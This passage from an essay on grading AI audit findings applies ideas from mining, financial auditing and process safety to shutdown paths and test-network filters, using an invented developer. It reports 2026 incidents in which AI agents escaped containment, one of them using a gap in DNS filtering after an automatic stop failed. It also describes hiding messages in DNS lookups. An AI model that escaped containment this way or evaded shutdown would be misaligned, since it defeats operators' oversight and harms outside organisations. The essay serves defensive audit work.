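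But the presumption doesn't end such disputes. Cumberland spent years arguing about whether to presume the fire and what counted as the hazard, and the judges in the asbestos case disagreed about which accident to presume. An AI company could argue about L instead. Brundage and colleagues have a procedure that would help under either rule. The company gets a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but the auditor keeps control of the criteria and the conclusions. The company could then correct the number of agent runs but couldn't veto the estimate of d.

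Many repairs are also too cheap to be worth arguing over. Restoring the night engineer's permission might cost £500 in staff time. In the first table above, the lapse adds £30 million to the expected loss from each emergency, so the repair pays for itself within a year if the annual chance of an emergency is above 1 in 60,000. An auditor who shows the company that figure may not need to defend any particular estimate of d.

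### The case for counting it

If auditors presume the emergency, nearly every defect in an emergency-only safeguard can lead to disaster. If an auditor then rates 36 of 40 findings as severe, managers know that the other four can wait, but the ratings don't help them decide which of the 36 to fix first.

This objection is weaker if the auditor reports scores as well as labels. The presumption removes only d, and the three findings about runaway agents still scored 30, 15 and 5. They would all get the same label on a yes-or-no scale, or if the top band started at 5. The scores are less useful for comparing findings about different emergencies, because the finding with the largest conceivable loss tends to rank first, however unlikely that loss is.

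The recent lack of pattern notices suggests that the S&S label hasn't led to the toughest enforcement for large numbers of mine operators. Plant Services notes that MSHA gives operators online calculators to track their S&S violations against the criteria for a notice, so some may be taking care to stay below the threshold. The lack of notices is only weak evidence that the presumption is harmless, because most kinds of S&S violation have nothing to do with emergencies and a lenient agency would also issue few notices.

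Critics of the presumption can also object that it moves money towards unlikely dangers. HSE Blog's *Mining Safety* (2026), which relays MSHA's figures second-hand, attributes 13 of the 33 deaths in American mines in 2025 to powered haulage, meaning vehicles and similar machinery. A better lifeline would not have stopped those accidents. Figures from the ICMM, the mining industry's council, weaken this objection. It linked 13 of the 39 deaths it recorded in 2025 to falls of rock and to sudden inflows of water, mud or gas, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *ICMM warns critical control failures driving mining's deadliest incidents* (2026). The council advises mines to identify the controls that prevent a catastrophe and to verify them routinely.

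Neither count measures the value of emergency-only safeguards. Rockfalls happen often enough to appear in one year's statistics, but the disasters that lifelines are meant for usually don't. The 29 deaths in the 2010 mine disaster average about 1.8 a year over the 16 years to 2025, far fewer than the deaths haulage caused in 2025 alone. A mine that can afford only one improvement should probably start with its vehicles. But the low average doesn't justify letting its lifelines decay, because emergency precautions may be part of the reason it is low.

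In the database example, a company that can afford only one repair this year and follows the presumption will fix the shutdown path. This reduces harm by £0.5 million a year, when the other repair would have reduced it by £1 million. That mistake is tolerable, given how uncertain d is. But if the shutdown emergency came once in 100,000 years, the same repair would be worth only £5,000 a year, and the presumed score would still be 500 because it ignores how likely the emergency is.

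The most serious objection to presuming the emergency is that an auditor can presume any catastrophe anyone can imagine. Replacing a loss of £1 billion with a loss of £1 trillion multiplies the presumed score by 1,000, and the auditor needs no evidence to do it. To score the larger loss at least as high as the smaller one, an auditor who weights by base rate would have to argue that it is at least a thousandth as likely. Mine inspectors have little room for this kind of abuse because they don't choose the emergency.

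### Who chose the emergency

Congress required lifelines after the mine disasters of 2006 and, as DOL OIG notes, also required operators to write emergency response plans. The inspector at the Cumberland Mine therefore didn't have to decide whether a fire was worth preparing for or whether lifelines were the right preparation.

This gives the mining presumption a justification that the court didn't fully state. By requiring lifelines, Congress had already decided that fires were likely enough to justify the expense, so a judge who treats a defective lifeline as less serious because fires are rare is reopening a decision that belongs to Congress.

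The same reasoning applies to AI only where a law or standard has made a similar choice. The closest example is the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems have a stop function. A provider can hardly defend leaving it out by saying that nobody will need it, since the Act requires it anyway. But the Act doesn't describe the emergency in which someone would use it, so L remains open. For a coding agent outside the high-risk category, no legislature has made such a choice, so the auditor has to choose the emergency and can't claim to be following someone else's decision.

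Mining also has the advantage that, once a judge presumes the fire, an experienced inspector can answer the remaining questions, such as whether a miner could reach the line and what carbon monoxide does to people who are slow to escape. An AI auditor who presumes a loss of control still has to estimate the harm, which may be harder than estimating the demand rate.

Experts disagree about what a loss of control is. A report summarised in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* found a wide variety of definitions. Some refer to losing reliable direction or oversight of a system, and others only to situations with no clear path to regaining control. The report proposes three categories: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Suppose the losses in these were £1 million, £100 million and £100 billion. For a shutdown path that fails half the time, the presumed score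 in millions of pounds would be 0.5, 50 or 50,000, depending on which category the auditor assumed. The highest score is 100,000 times the lowest, whereas the high and low estimates of d differ by a factor of 1,800. Under base-rate weighting, the lower likelihood of the worst category would offset at least some of the difference in scores.

If the company chooses the emergency, it can choose one that its safeguards already handle. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors, and that developers tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. An auditor can fairly judge a company's safeguards against any emergency its policy names, but should not assume the policy names every emergency that matters.

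Auditors have more independence, but it is limited. If each auditor chooses which emergency to presume, two auditors could give the same broken command very different ratings, and a company could hire the one who presumes a milder emergency.

A public authority would be a better choice, and California may provide one. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed independent organisations would turn the standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, UA.News reports in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Mining has a similar arrangement, in which Congress and MSHA write the rules and inspectors apply them. The Chinese government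 is extending its emergency-response framework, which covers prevention, warning, response and recovery, to advanced AI. But *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning, the phases in which an auditor would need them, as still under development.

### What evidence a presumption needs

The California recommendations include a standard of evidence for a different decision: whether to order a company to halt a model. State officials could do so if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News, the order would take effect at once, the developer could challenge it in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.

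An auditor should need less evidence to presume an emergency than a company needs to justify a halt, because a severe rating costs the company far less. Suppose a halt costs £50 million, the repair prompted by a severe rating costs £50,000, and either would prevent a £1 billion loss. The halt is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 1 in 20, and the repair if it is above 1 in 20,000.

Requiring that the emergency has happened before would also be too strict. The fuel industry did not expect an explosion like Buncefield, and an AI auditor who waited for a precedent would be no help in the first emergency of each kind.

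A workable requirement is for the auditor to write out each step from the present system to the harm and give evidence for each step. The evidence should show that agents of similar ability have attempted this sort of action, even if only in a test. It should also show that the audited system gives its agents the access they would need, or a plausible way to get it. The auditor should be able to explain why the harm would follow if nobody stopped the agents.

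After the incidents of summer 2026, a scenario in which an agent leaves a test network and attacks another company's servers easily meets this requirement. One in which an agent cuts off a city's electricity might meet it at a company whose agents hold credentials for grid equipment, but probably not at a company whose agents sort invoices. The requirement uses likelihood only to decide which emergencies an auditor may presume, and it doesn't require a figure for d.

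### AI proposals that come close

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the mining presumption to AI audits, or a criticism of one. Researchers looking to other industries for ideas about AI regulation have studied other agencies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work on the powers of the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible models. It also cites Wasil's recommendation of "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below set thresholds. Showing this normally requires an estimate of likelihood, so the recommendation weighs against the presumption.

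One of the California recommendations would have a similar effect to the presumption. Jefferson Public Radio reports that developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that the developers' own AIs must not be able to compromise the kill switches. A company whose shutdown path didn't work would fail the requirement, however rarely anyone expected to use it. The requirement would also give AI auditors the legislative choice they currently lack. But a pass-or-fail demonstration doesn't settle how to grade a path that works nine times in ten. The recommendations are not yet law, and the legislature returns on 7 December. Wiblin thinks a court challenge is a bigger risk to California's rules than Congress overriding them.

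*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says more about what should follow a finding. Work that passes conditionally gets a deadline for repairs and a named manager responsible for them. The consequences of a failed audit should grow with "the severity and risk of the failure" and with the unit's other recent failures. This wording includes both severity and risk but gives no rule for cases in which they diverge. The proposal does contain a different kind of presumption. If auditors cannot assess a piece of work, it goes on hold under the same constraints as a failure until the audit meeting. Applied to a shutdown path, this would mean presuming a high q until the company provides evidence, and it would leave d unchanged.

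Internal auditors may use likelihood before there is any finding to rate. In the risk-based model that Gomez and colleagues describe, the company's risk profile determines the audit priorities, and the board approves the audit plan. If the board considers a runaway agent unlikely, auditors may never test the shutdown path, so they would find no defects in it to rate as severe. A company that presumes the emergency when rating severity should therefore also include its emergency-only safeguards in the audit plan, regardless of how often it expects to need them.

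### Four compromises

An auditor could presume only the emergencies that a published standard names. The voluntary practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA offer a starting point, defining a control incident as one where agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. National Law Review lists examples from outside computer security, including moving physical equipment without authorisation, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments.

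A list like this gives companies fair warning and stops auditors from inventing catastrophes. But an unauthorised payment could be £50 or £50 million, so the standard would also have to state a scale. It might specify that every running copy is out of control for an hour with its current permissions. The federal definition also leaves out agents that an attacker has tricked, and any list will omit emergencies that nobody has thought of yet.

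A minimum plausibility is more flexible. The auditor would presume any emergency expected more often than, say, once in 10,000 years and ignore the rest. For break-ins at outside organisations, this would end the argument about d, since even the low estimate in the previous section is about 210 times that minimum. If the range of estimates extends both above and below the minimum, the company should have to show that the likelihood is below it, because the company has the logs.

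The frequency floor excludes more expected harm as L grows. For a £1 billion loss, it excludes emergencies with an expected harm of up to £100,000 a year. For a £1 trillion loss, it excludes up to £100 million a year, which seems too much to ignore. Setting the floor at £100,000 of expected loss a year instead would include the £1 trillion emergency even at odds of 1 in 10 million a year, and nobody could defend or refute an estimate that low. For rating individual findings, the frequency floor is probably the less flawed of the two. A company can consider the very largest catastrophes separately, when it decides whether to run the system at all.

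The auditor could also report severity and likelihood as separate figures and let the reader weigh them, as software security teams do. The finding about company-wide shutdown would read "£500 million if the emergency happens; expected once in 100 to 10,000 years". A director who doubts the range can substitute another, which isn't possible if the auditor has multiplied the two figures together. But two separate figures don't rank the repairs, and a manager short of money will be tempted to quote whichever one justifies waiting.

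The remaining option is the arrangement used in workplace safety, which presumes the emergency when classifying severity and considers likelihood afterwards. For an AI finding, likelihood could set the deadline for repair. If the company will accept £10,000 of expected harm while it waits, the database finding, with expected harm of £1 million a year, would get just under four days, and the shutdown finding, at £500,000 a year, would get about a week. If the shutdown emergency came once in 100,000 years, the deadline would be two years, so the severe classification would have had very little effect.

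A maximum deadline would prevent this. If every severe finding had to be repaired within 30 days, the likelihood of the emergency could shorten that period but not extend it. This combination seems the best of the four for emergencies that meet the evidence requirement, since it uses d where a rough estimate is good enough and limits what a company gains by disputing the estimate. A 30-day deadline would be unreasonable for a shutdown path that takes six months to rebuild. In that case the auditor could accept a temporary measure that reduces L, such as running fewer copies of the agent until the new path works.

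## Assigning the rating and defending it

An auditor can rate a finding in seven steps if they assume the emergency has occurred when they set the grade and use its likelihood only to set the repair deadline.

1. Name the emergency and its source, which could be a law, the company's own policy or a documented incident. For agents that break out of a test, the auditor could cite OpenAI's account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. There is no past case of a catastrophic loss of control to cite, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, so an auditor who presumes one has to give evidence for each step that leads to it.
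2. State the hazard as what happens when the safeguard fails in that emergency, for example that agents on rented machines keep attacking other companies because the shutdown command doesn't reach them. Carlucci and colleagues define a hazard as a state that leads to losses under worst-case conditions, but an auditor should use the conditions of the named emergency, because the worst imaginable conditions make almost any defect catastrophic.
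3. Estimate q and L for that emergency. L includes only the extra loss when the safeguard fails.
4. Decide how much credit other safeguards earn, and reduce the expected loss by that much.
5. Assign the grade, using a scale that the auditor fixed before seeing the findings.
6. Record d separately, as a range.
7. Say what would change the grade, in either direction. A grade that assumes 150 agents on rented machines may be too low once there are 500.

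Financial auditing has useful rules about evidence for the third step. *AS 2201*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditors of companies listed in the United States, requires separate tests of whether a control would work if staff used it as intended and whether it works for the people who actually use it. The standard ranks four kinds of test from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, reading documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works. Auditors also generally need less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than to conclude that it does. For example, one failed attempt from the night engineer's account shows that the permission has lapsed, but one successful attempt is weak evidence that the permission will still work next month.

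### Which other safeguards earn credit

The fourth step often decides the grade. Mining law gives no credit for redundant measures, while financial auditing and process safety (the engineering of fuel depots and chemical plants) do, each under its own conditions.

A financial auditor rates the severity of a weak control by the size of the possible error in the accounts and whether there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will miss it. The rating doesn't depend on whether an error has occurred. The auditor also considers compensating controls, which are other checks that might catch the same error. The PCAOB allows credit for one only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that could be material, meaning large enough to matter to investors.

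An example in PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, which AS 2201 replaced, shows how other checks affect a rating. A company has a weakness in its controls over transactions between its own subsidiaries. Monthly checks by staff should catch a material error, so the auditor rates the weakness one grade below the most severe. The auditor can't dismiss it, because the monthly checks would miss smaller errors that still matter.

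For a shutdown path, precision has to include speed and scale. A monthly check may be quick enough for published accounts, but agents can do damage in minutes. An alarm that goes off when the company's cloud bill doubles might catch 1,000 runaway copies but miss 50. In July 2026, OpenAI started revoking affected credentials on the 19th, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Revoking credentials that late might prevent further damage, but a rater should not credit it with preventing the break-in.

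Process safety puts more weight on independence. *LOPA*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), requires a layer of protection to be effective, auditable, and independent of both the event that starts the accident and the parts of other layers. The international standard that Chambers and Pearson (2011) quote in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* similarly requires a layer to be specific to one hazardous event, independent, dependable, and auditable.

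Chambers and Pearson describe mistakes that British regulators found in companies' studies of petrol tanks after the Buncefield explosion. Many companies claimed credit for an alarm without saying who would respond to it or how that person would stop the flow of fuel. An AI company makes the same mistake if it counts an alert as a safeguard when nobody is assigned to stop the agents. Chambers and Pearson also warn about layers of protection that share a part. If two alarms depend on operators closing the same valve, a stuck valve defeats both.

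The strict process-safety rule gives no credit to a layer that depends partly on another. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* calls this pessimistic, but says that treating the layer as fully independent may be too optimistic. The strict rule is partly due to a limitation of the method. Casey explains in *Limitations and misuse of LOPA* that layer of protection analysis can't handle shared causes mathematically, and that engineers who need to include them can use fault trees, which map how combinations of failures lead to an accident. An auditor with only two safeguards to consider can use a much simpler formula.

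### How often two safeguards fail together

In a common-cause failure, one event disables several safeguards at once. Suppose a shutdown command and its backup each fail in 10% of emergencies. If they fail independently, both fail in 1% of emergencies (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from causes that disable both. Shared causes defeat the pair in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of emergencies. Separate causes happen to coincide in another 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.81%. The pair therefore fails about 1.8% of the time. Engineers write the shared fraction as β, the beta factor:

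chance that both fail ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | Both fail, if each fails 10% of the time | Both fail, if each fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.11% |
| 12% | 2.0% | 0.13% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 0.21% |

Assuming independence understates the risk by more when the safeguards are reliable. With β at 10%, the probability that two safeguards both fail is 1.8 times the independent estimate if each fails 10% of the time, and 11 times if each fails 1% of the time. Shared causes of failure also limit how much extra backups help. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in 0.1% of emergencies if they were independent, but in about 1.1% if a tenth of their failures come from a cause that disables all three.

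Zio (2025), in a lecture on nuclear and industrial risk, warns that ignoring dependent failures grossly underestimates the risk. In an extreme case from one of the petrol-tank studies, a second operator checked the first operator's reading of the fuel level. The company gave each an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. If a tenth of their errors had a shared cause, such as the same bad training, the combined rate would be about 1 in 9,900, or 100 times higher. Chambers and Pearson add that 1 in 1,000 was already very low for one operator, and that the company hadn't justified it.

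Field data suggest that engineers have tended to underestimate shared failures. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggests a β of 12% for shutdown valves, where the industry's handbook had assumed 5%. Its values for other safety equipment range from 11% to 20%, against 5% to 7% in the handbook. The installations differed widely, and some had no shared failures for certain kinds of equipment.

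Nobody seems to have published a value of β for AI safeguards, so an auditor has to guess. Ten per cent is a reasonable starting value, but the auditor should also try 5% and 20% to see whether the grade changes.

An auditor who has already found that the shutdown command doesn't work needs to know the chance that the backup fails too. With both values of q at 10% and β at 10%, this is 1.81% ÷ 10%, or about 18%, compared with 10% if the failures were independent. That figure averages over every possible reason for the first failure. If the auditor knows the reason, it is better to check directly whether it also affects the backup. For example, if the command misses some machines because they aren't on the company's list, a backup that uses the same list will always miss them too.

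According to Rausand's *Common Cause Failures*, looking for shared causes means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. Failures with a shared cause don't have to happen at the same time. Damp air in a room can ruin several gas detectors, with long gaps between the failures. Similarly, a policy that cancels unused permissions could disable a shutdown command in March and its backup in June without anyone noticing either failure.

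Carlucci and colleagues warn that ordinary variation in how people work can gradually make safeguards less independent. For instance, if engineers move two shutdown tools to one login service to save effort, both tools may still pass their usual tests even though they now depend on the same service.

### Three findings at an invented developer

The company in this example is invented, as are its losses and grade boundaries. It runs 900 copies of an agent on its own machines and 150 on rented ones. In the presumed emergency, all the copies start attacking outside systems, and each does £4,000 of damage an hour. The company also tests new models on a closed network.

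The auditor grades expected loss as Low (less than £100,000), Moderate (£100,000 to £1 million), High (£1 million to £10 million) or Critical (£10 million or more). To use this scale for both rules, the auditor counts exactly one emergency when presuming that one occurs, and the expected number per year when weighting by base rate.

The auditor credits a backup only if tests show with 95% confidence that it works more than half the time. That takes at least five tests without a failure. Once a backup passes, the auditor uses the best estimate of its failure rate. The cutoff for credit is a judgement, and a stricter auditor could set a higher one.

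The first finding is that the shutdown command doesn't reach the rented machines, so q is 1 for the agents running there. The auditor assumes these agents would run for 40 hours before the supplier cut them off, which gives an L of 150 × 40 × £4,000, or £24 million. As a backup, staff can suspend the rented account through the supplier's website. They have done this successfully in eight tests, so the auditor puts the backup's ordinary failure rate at 1 in 10. But one emergency in ten would also take down the login service that staff need to reach the website. The backup's failure rate in an emergency is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19, and the expected loss falls to about £4.6 million.

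In the second finding, the filter for outbound traffic from the test network blocks ordinary web traffic but not lookups in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. Agents can hide messages in these lookups. The auditor estimates that half of the agents that try to get out would find the gap, and that a resulting break-in at another company would cost £4 million, so the expected loss is £2 million. The developer has a monitor that should stop the test automatically, but nobody has tried the automatic stop, so the auditor gives it no credit.

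The third finding is that nobody with authority to order a shutdown is reachable between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. If emergencies are equally likely at any hour, q is one third. An emergency that starts at night would last four hours on average before someone arrived, so L for the company's own machines is 900 × 4 × £4,000, or £14.4 million. The expected loss is £4.8 million. A security contractor who works nights can disconnect these machines without permission, though not the rented ones. The auditor asked the contractor to do this on ten nights without warning, and the contractor did it in time on nine. With an estimated failure rate of about 1 in 6, the expected loss falls to £800,000.

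Gomez and colleagues would place the first two findings in a system-level audit, which tests whether controls work in live operation. They would place the third in a governance-level audit, which covers escalation and override. They expect governance audits to stay valid longest because the people with authority rarely change. That seems doubtful for a night rota, which might change every week.

For the emergency in the first and third findings, the low estimate of d is once in 1,000 years and the high estimate is once in ten years. For an agent that tries to leave the test network, the low estimate is once in 50 years and the high estimate is ten times a year.

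| Finding | Credit given | Emergency presumed | Low d | High d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command misses rented machines | None | £24 million: Critical | £24,000: Low | £2.4 million: High |
| Command misses rented machines | Supplier's website | £4.6 million: High | £4,600: Low | £460,000: Moderate |
| Gap in network filter | None | £2 million: High | £40,000: Low | £20 million: Critical |
| Gap in network filter | None earned, since the automatic stop is untested | £2 million: High | £40,000: Low | £20 million: Critical |
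| Nobody authorised at night | None | £4.8 million: High | £4,800: Low | £480,000: Moderate |
| Nobody authorised at night | Security contractor | £800,000: Moderate | £800: Low | £80,000: Low |

If the auditor used the low estimates of d, all three findings would be Low and the credit wouldn't matter. With the high estimates, the filter would be the worst finding by a wide margin. Its grade would be higher than under the presumption, because the presumption is one emergency and the high estimate is ten a year. If the company's logs showed that agents do try to leave that often, the filter would no longer be an emergency-only safeguard, and the auditor should rate it on its actual record.

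The table rates each finding separately, so it leaves out how the first and third make each other worse. The PCAOB tells financial auditors to consider deficiencies in combination, because several weaknesses in the same area can add up to a more serious one. Nobody reachable at night has authority to suspend the rented account, so in a night-time emergency the agents on rented machines run for four hours on average before anyone can use the supplier's website. They do £2.4 million of damage, and a working day-time backup would have prevented 81% of it. Since a third of emergencies start at night, the expected loss for the first finding rises by about £650,000, from £4.6 million to £5.2 million, and its rating stays High.

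The auditor should raise the rating for the lack of night cover from the Moderate in the table to High. Providing cover would save £800,000 per emergency on the company's own machines and £650,000 on the rented ones, or about £1.45 million in total. The same £650,000 is also part of another finding's total, so adding the two totals would count it twice. With this change, all three findings are rated High.

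### Writing the justification

The network filter is a good example because a similar gap led to a real incident. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS lookups and used it to reach a public chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model had been trying to identify the author of a blog post.

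The monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, which cites OpenAI's report. An automatic stop mechanism failed, so engineers had to stop the run by hand, according to Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, which cites Fortune. OpenAI had already improved its security after the Hugging Face attack, but the upgrades were insufficient, Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

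This incident is good evidence that agents can find such a gap and that an automatic stop can fail. It is poor evidence for a loss of £4 million, because the agent contacted a chatbot and isn't known to have broken into anything. The July attack is better evidence for that part of the estimate.

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Below is a short example of a justification for the filter finding. The test results in it are invented.

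> We rate the gap in the test network's outbound filter as High. The filter blocks web traffic but allows DNS lookups, which an agent can use to communicate with outside servers. We have high assurance that the gap exists, because we found it by testing the live filter, and moderate assurance in our estimate of the loss. We presume that an agent under test tries to reach another organisation's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, because the developer tests models of similar ability. The agent could get out through the gap and break into an outside system before anyone stops it. Our test agents found the gap in 6 of 12 attempts, and the developer's security team estimates that one break-in would cost £4 million, so the expected loss per emergency is £2 million. We did not reduce this estimate for the automatic stop, because nobody has tested it. We expect this emergency between once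 in 50 years and ten times a year, a range that did not affect the grade and that the developer could narrow by searching its logs for past attempts. The developer should block DNS lookups except to approved domains, and we will close the finding when our agents can no longer get out. We would lower the grade to Moderate if the automatic stop passed five tests on different days, each time stopping the agent within ten minutes of its first outside connection. We would raise it to Critical if the estimated cost of a break-in reached £20 million.

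The repair also needs testing. Mediafax reports that after the September incident, OpenAI added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should be enough. An auditor checking a repair like this should switch off each block in turn and test the other. If both blocks use the same list of approved domains, one wrong entry could open both.

The auditor should also check how staff decide whether an agent got out. In some cases at OpenAI, an agent sent requests to the outside but didn't get the information it wanted, and staff took that failure as a sign that it hadn't reached the outside. If a log recorded only successful theft, a filter that let requests through would appear to work.

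### The developer's strongest objection

The developer would probably concede the gap but dispute how much credit the automatic stop should get. It could say that the auditor calculates as if an untested stop always fails, which nobody believes. Engineers built the stop for this purpose, and the monitor that triggers it has raised correct alerts before. Someone who knew nothing about the stop might guess that it works half the time. That would halve the expected loss to £1 million, the bottom of High, and any higher success rate would make the grade Moderate. Process engineers also regard it as pessimistic to ignore partial protection.

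This is a good objection, and the auditor should admit that a failure rate of 100% isn't a realistic estimate. The auditor gives no credit because the company claims that the stop works and can easily produce the evidence. Chambers and Pearson take a similar view of petrol tanks, writing that British government policy requires the analyst to use conservative values where evidence is uncertain or missing. If auditors gave a company the benefit of the doubt, it would have little reason to run a test that might go badly.

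The auditor can also cite the September incident, in which an automatic stop failed in almost exactly this situation. That failure makes "it probably works" hard to accept without a test, although one failure isn't enough to show how often such stops fail.

The auditor can then propose settling the matter by testing the stop five times. If it works every time, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 45% of the time. The best estimate of its failure rate would be 1 in 7, which lowers the expected loss to about £290,000. If the developer is right about the stop, it can have its Moderate grade within a week or two.

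This reply is weaker when a test would be dangerous or very expensive. A company can't repeatedly cut the power to a data centre that serves hospitals to prove that the switch works. Giving no credit in that case would punish the company for being careful, so the auditor should give partial credit for tests of the parts or a test at a smaller site.

### Common errors and how to spot them

One error is to count likelihood twice, for example by multiplying the loss by d and then lowering the rating another grade because the emergency is "unlikely anyway". For the command's failure to reach the rented machines, where d is one in ten, applying d once gives an expected loss of £2.4 million a year, which is High. Applying it twice gives £240,000, which is Moderate. The sign of this error is that the same reason is used to support two different numbers. Chambers and Pearson found it in the petrol-tank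 studies, where some companies used low staffing to argue that nobody would be near the tank, and then used it again to argue that an explosion would be unlikely to kill anyone who was.

An auditor can also err by assuming an emergency so extreme that no safeguard could help. Suppose the agents already control the login service, every cloud account and the engineers' phones. Even a perfect shutdown command would fail, so the defect adds nothing to the loss, however large the loss is. To spot this error, the auditor can recalculate the loss as if the company had made the recommended repair. If the answer hardly changes, the emergency is too extreme to use in rating this safeguard, although it might be a reason not to run the system at all.

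Crediting untested backups is probably the easiest mistake to make, because a backup looks reassuring on a diagram. *Auditing IPLs using safety critical functions manuals* reports that engineers usually confirm that a layer is effective and independent during the original analysis, but often don't consider how to audit it until someone has to. Signs of this mistake include a backup with a failure rate but no test date, and a number that nobody can trace. One engineer told the British reviewers that his company had always used its human-error figures and that he didn't know where they came from.

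The last error is to grade the plan instead of the safeguard. A company may have an excellent shutdown procedure and a command that doesn't work, so the grade for the shutdown path should depend mainly on the command. Poor documents can still raise q if the night engineer relies on them. An auditor can spot this error by asking whether the company could improve its grade just by editing a document. For example, if the command misses 150 agents, rewriting the procedure to mention them shouldn't close the finding, because the agents would still be running.
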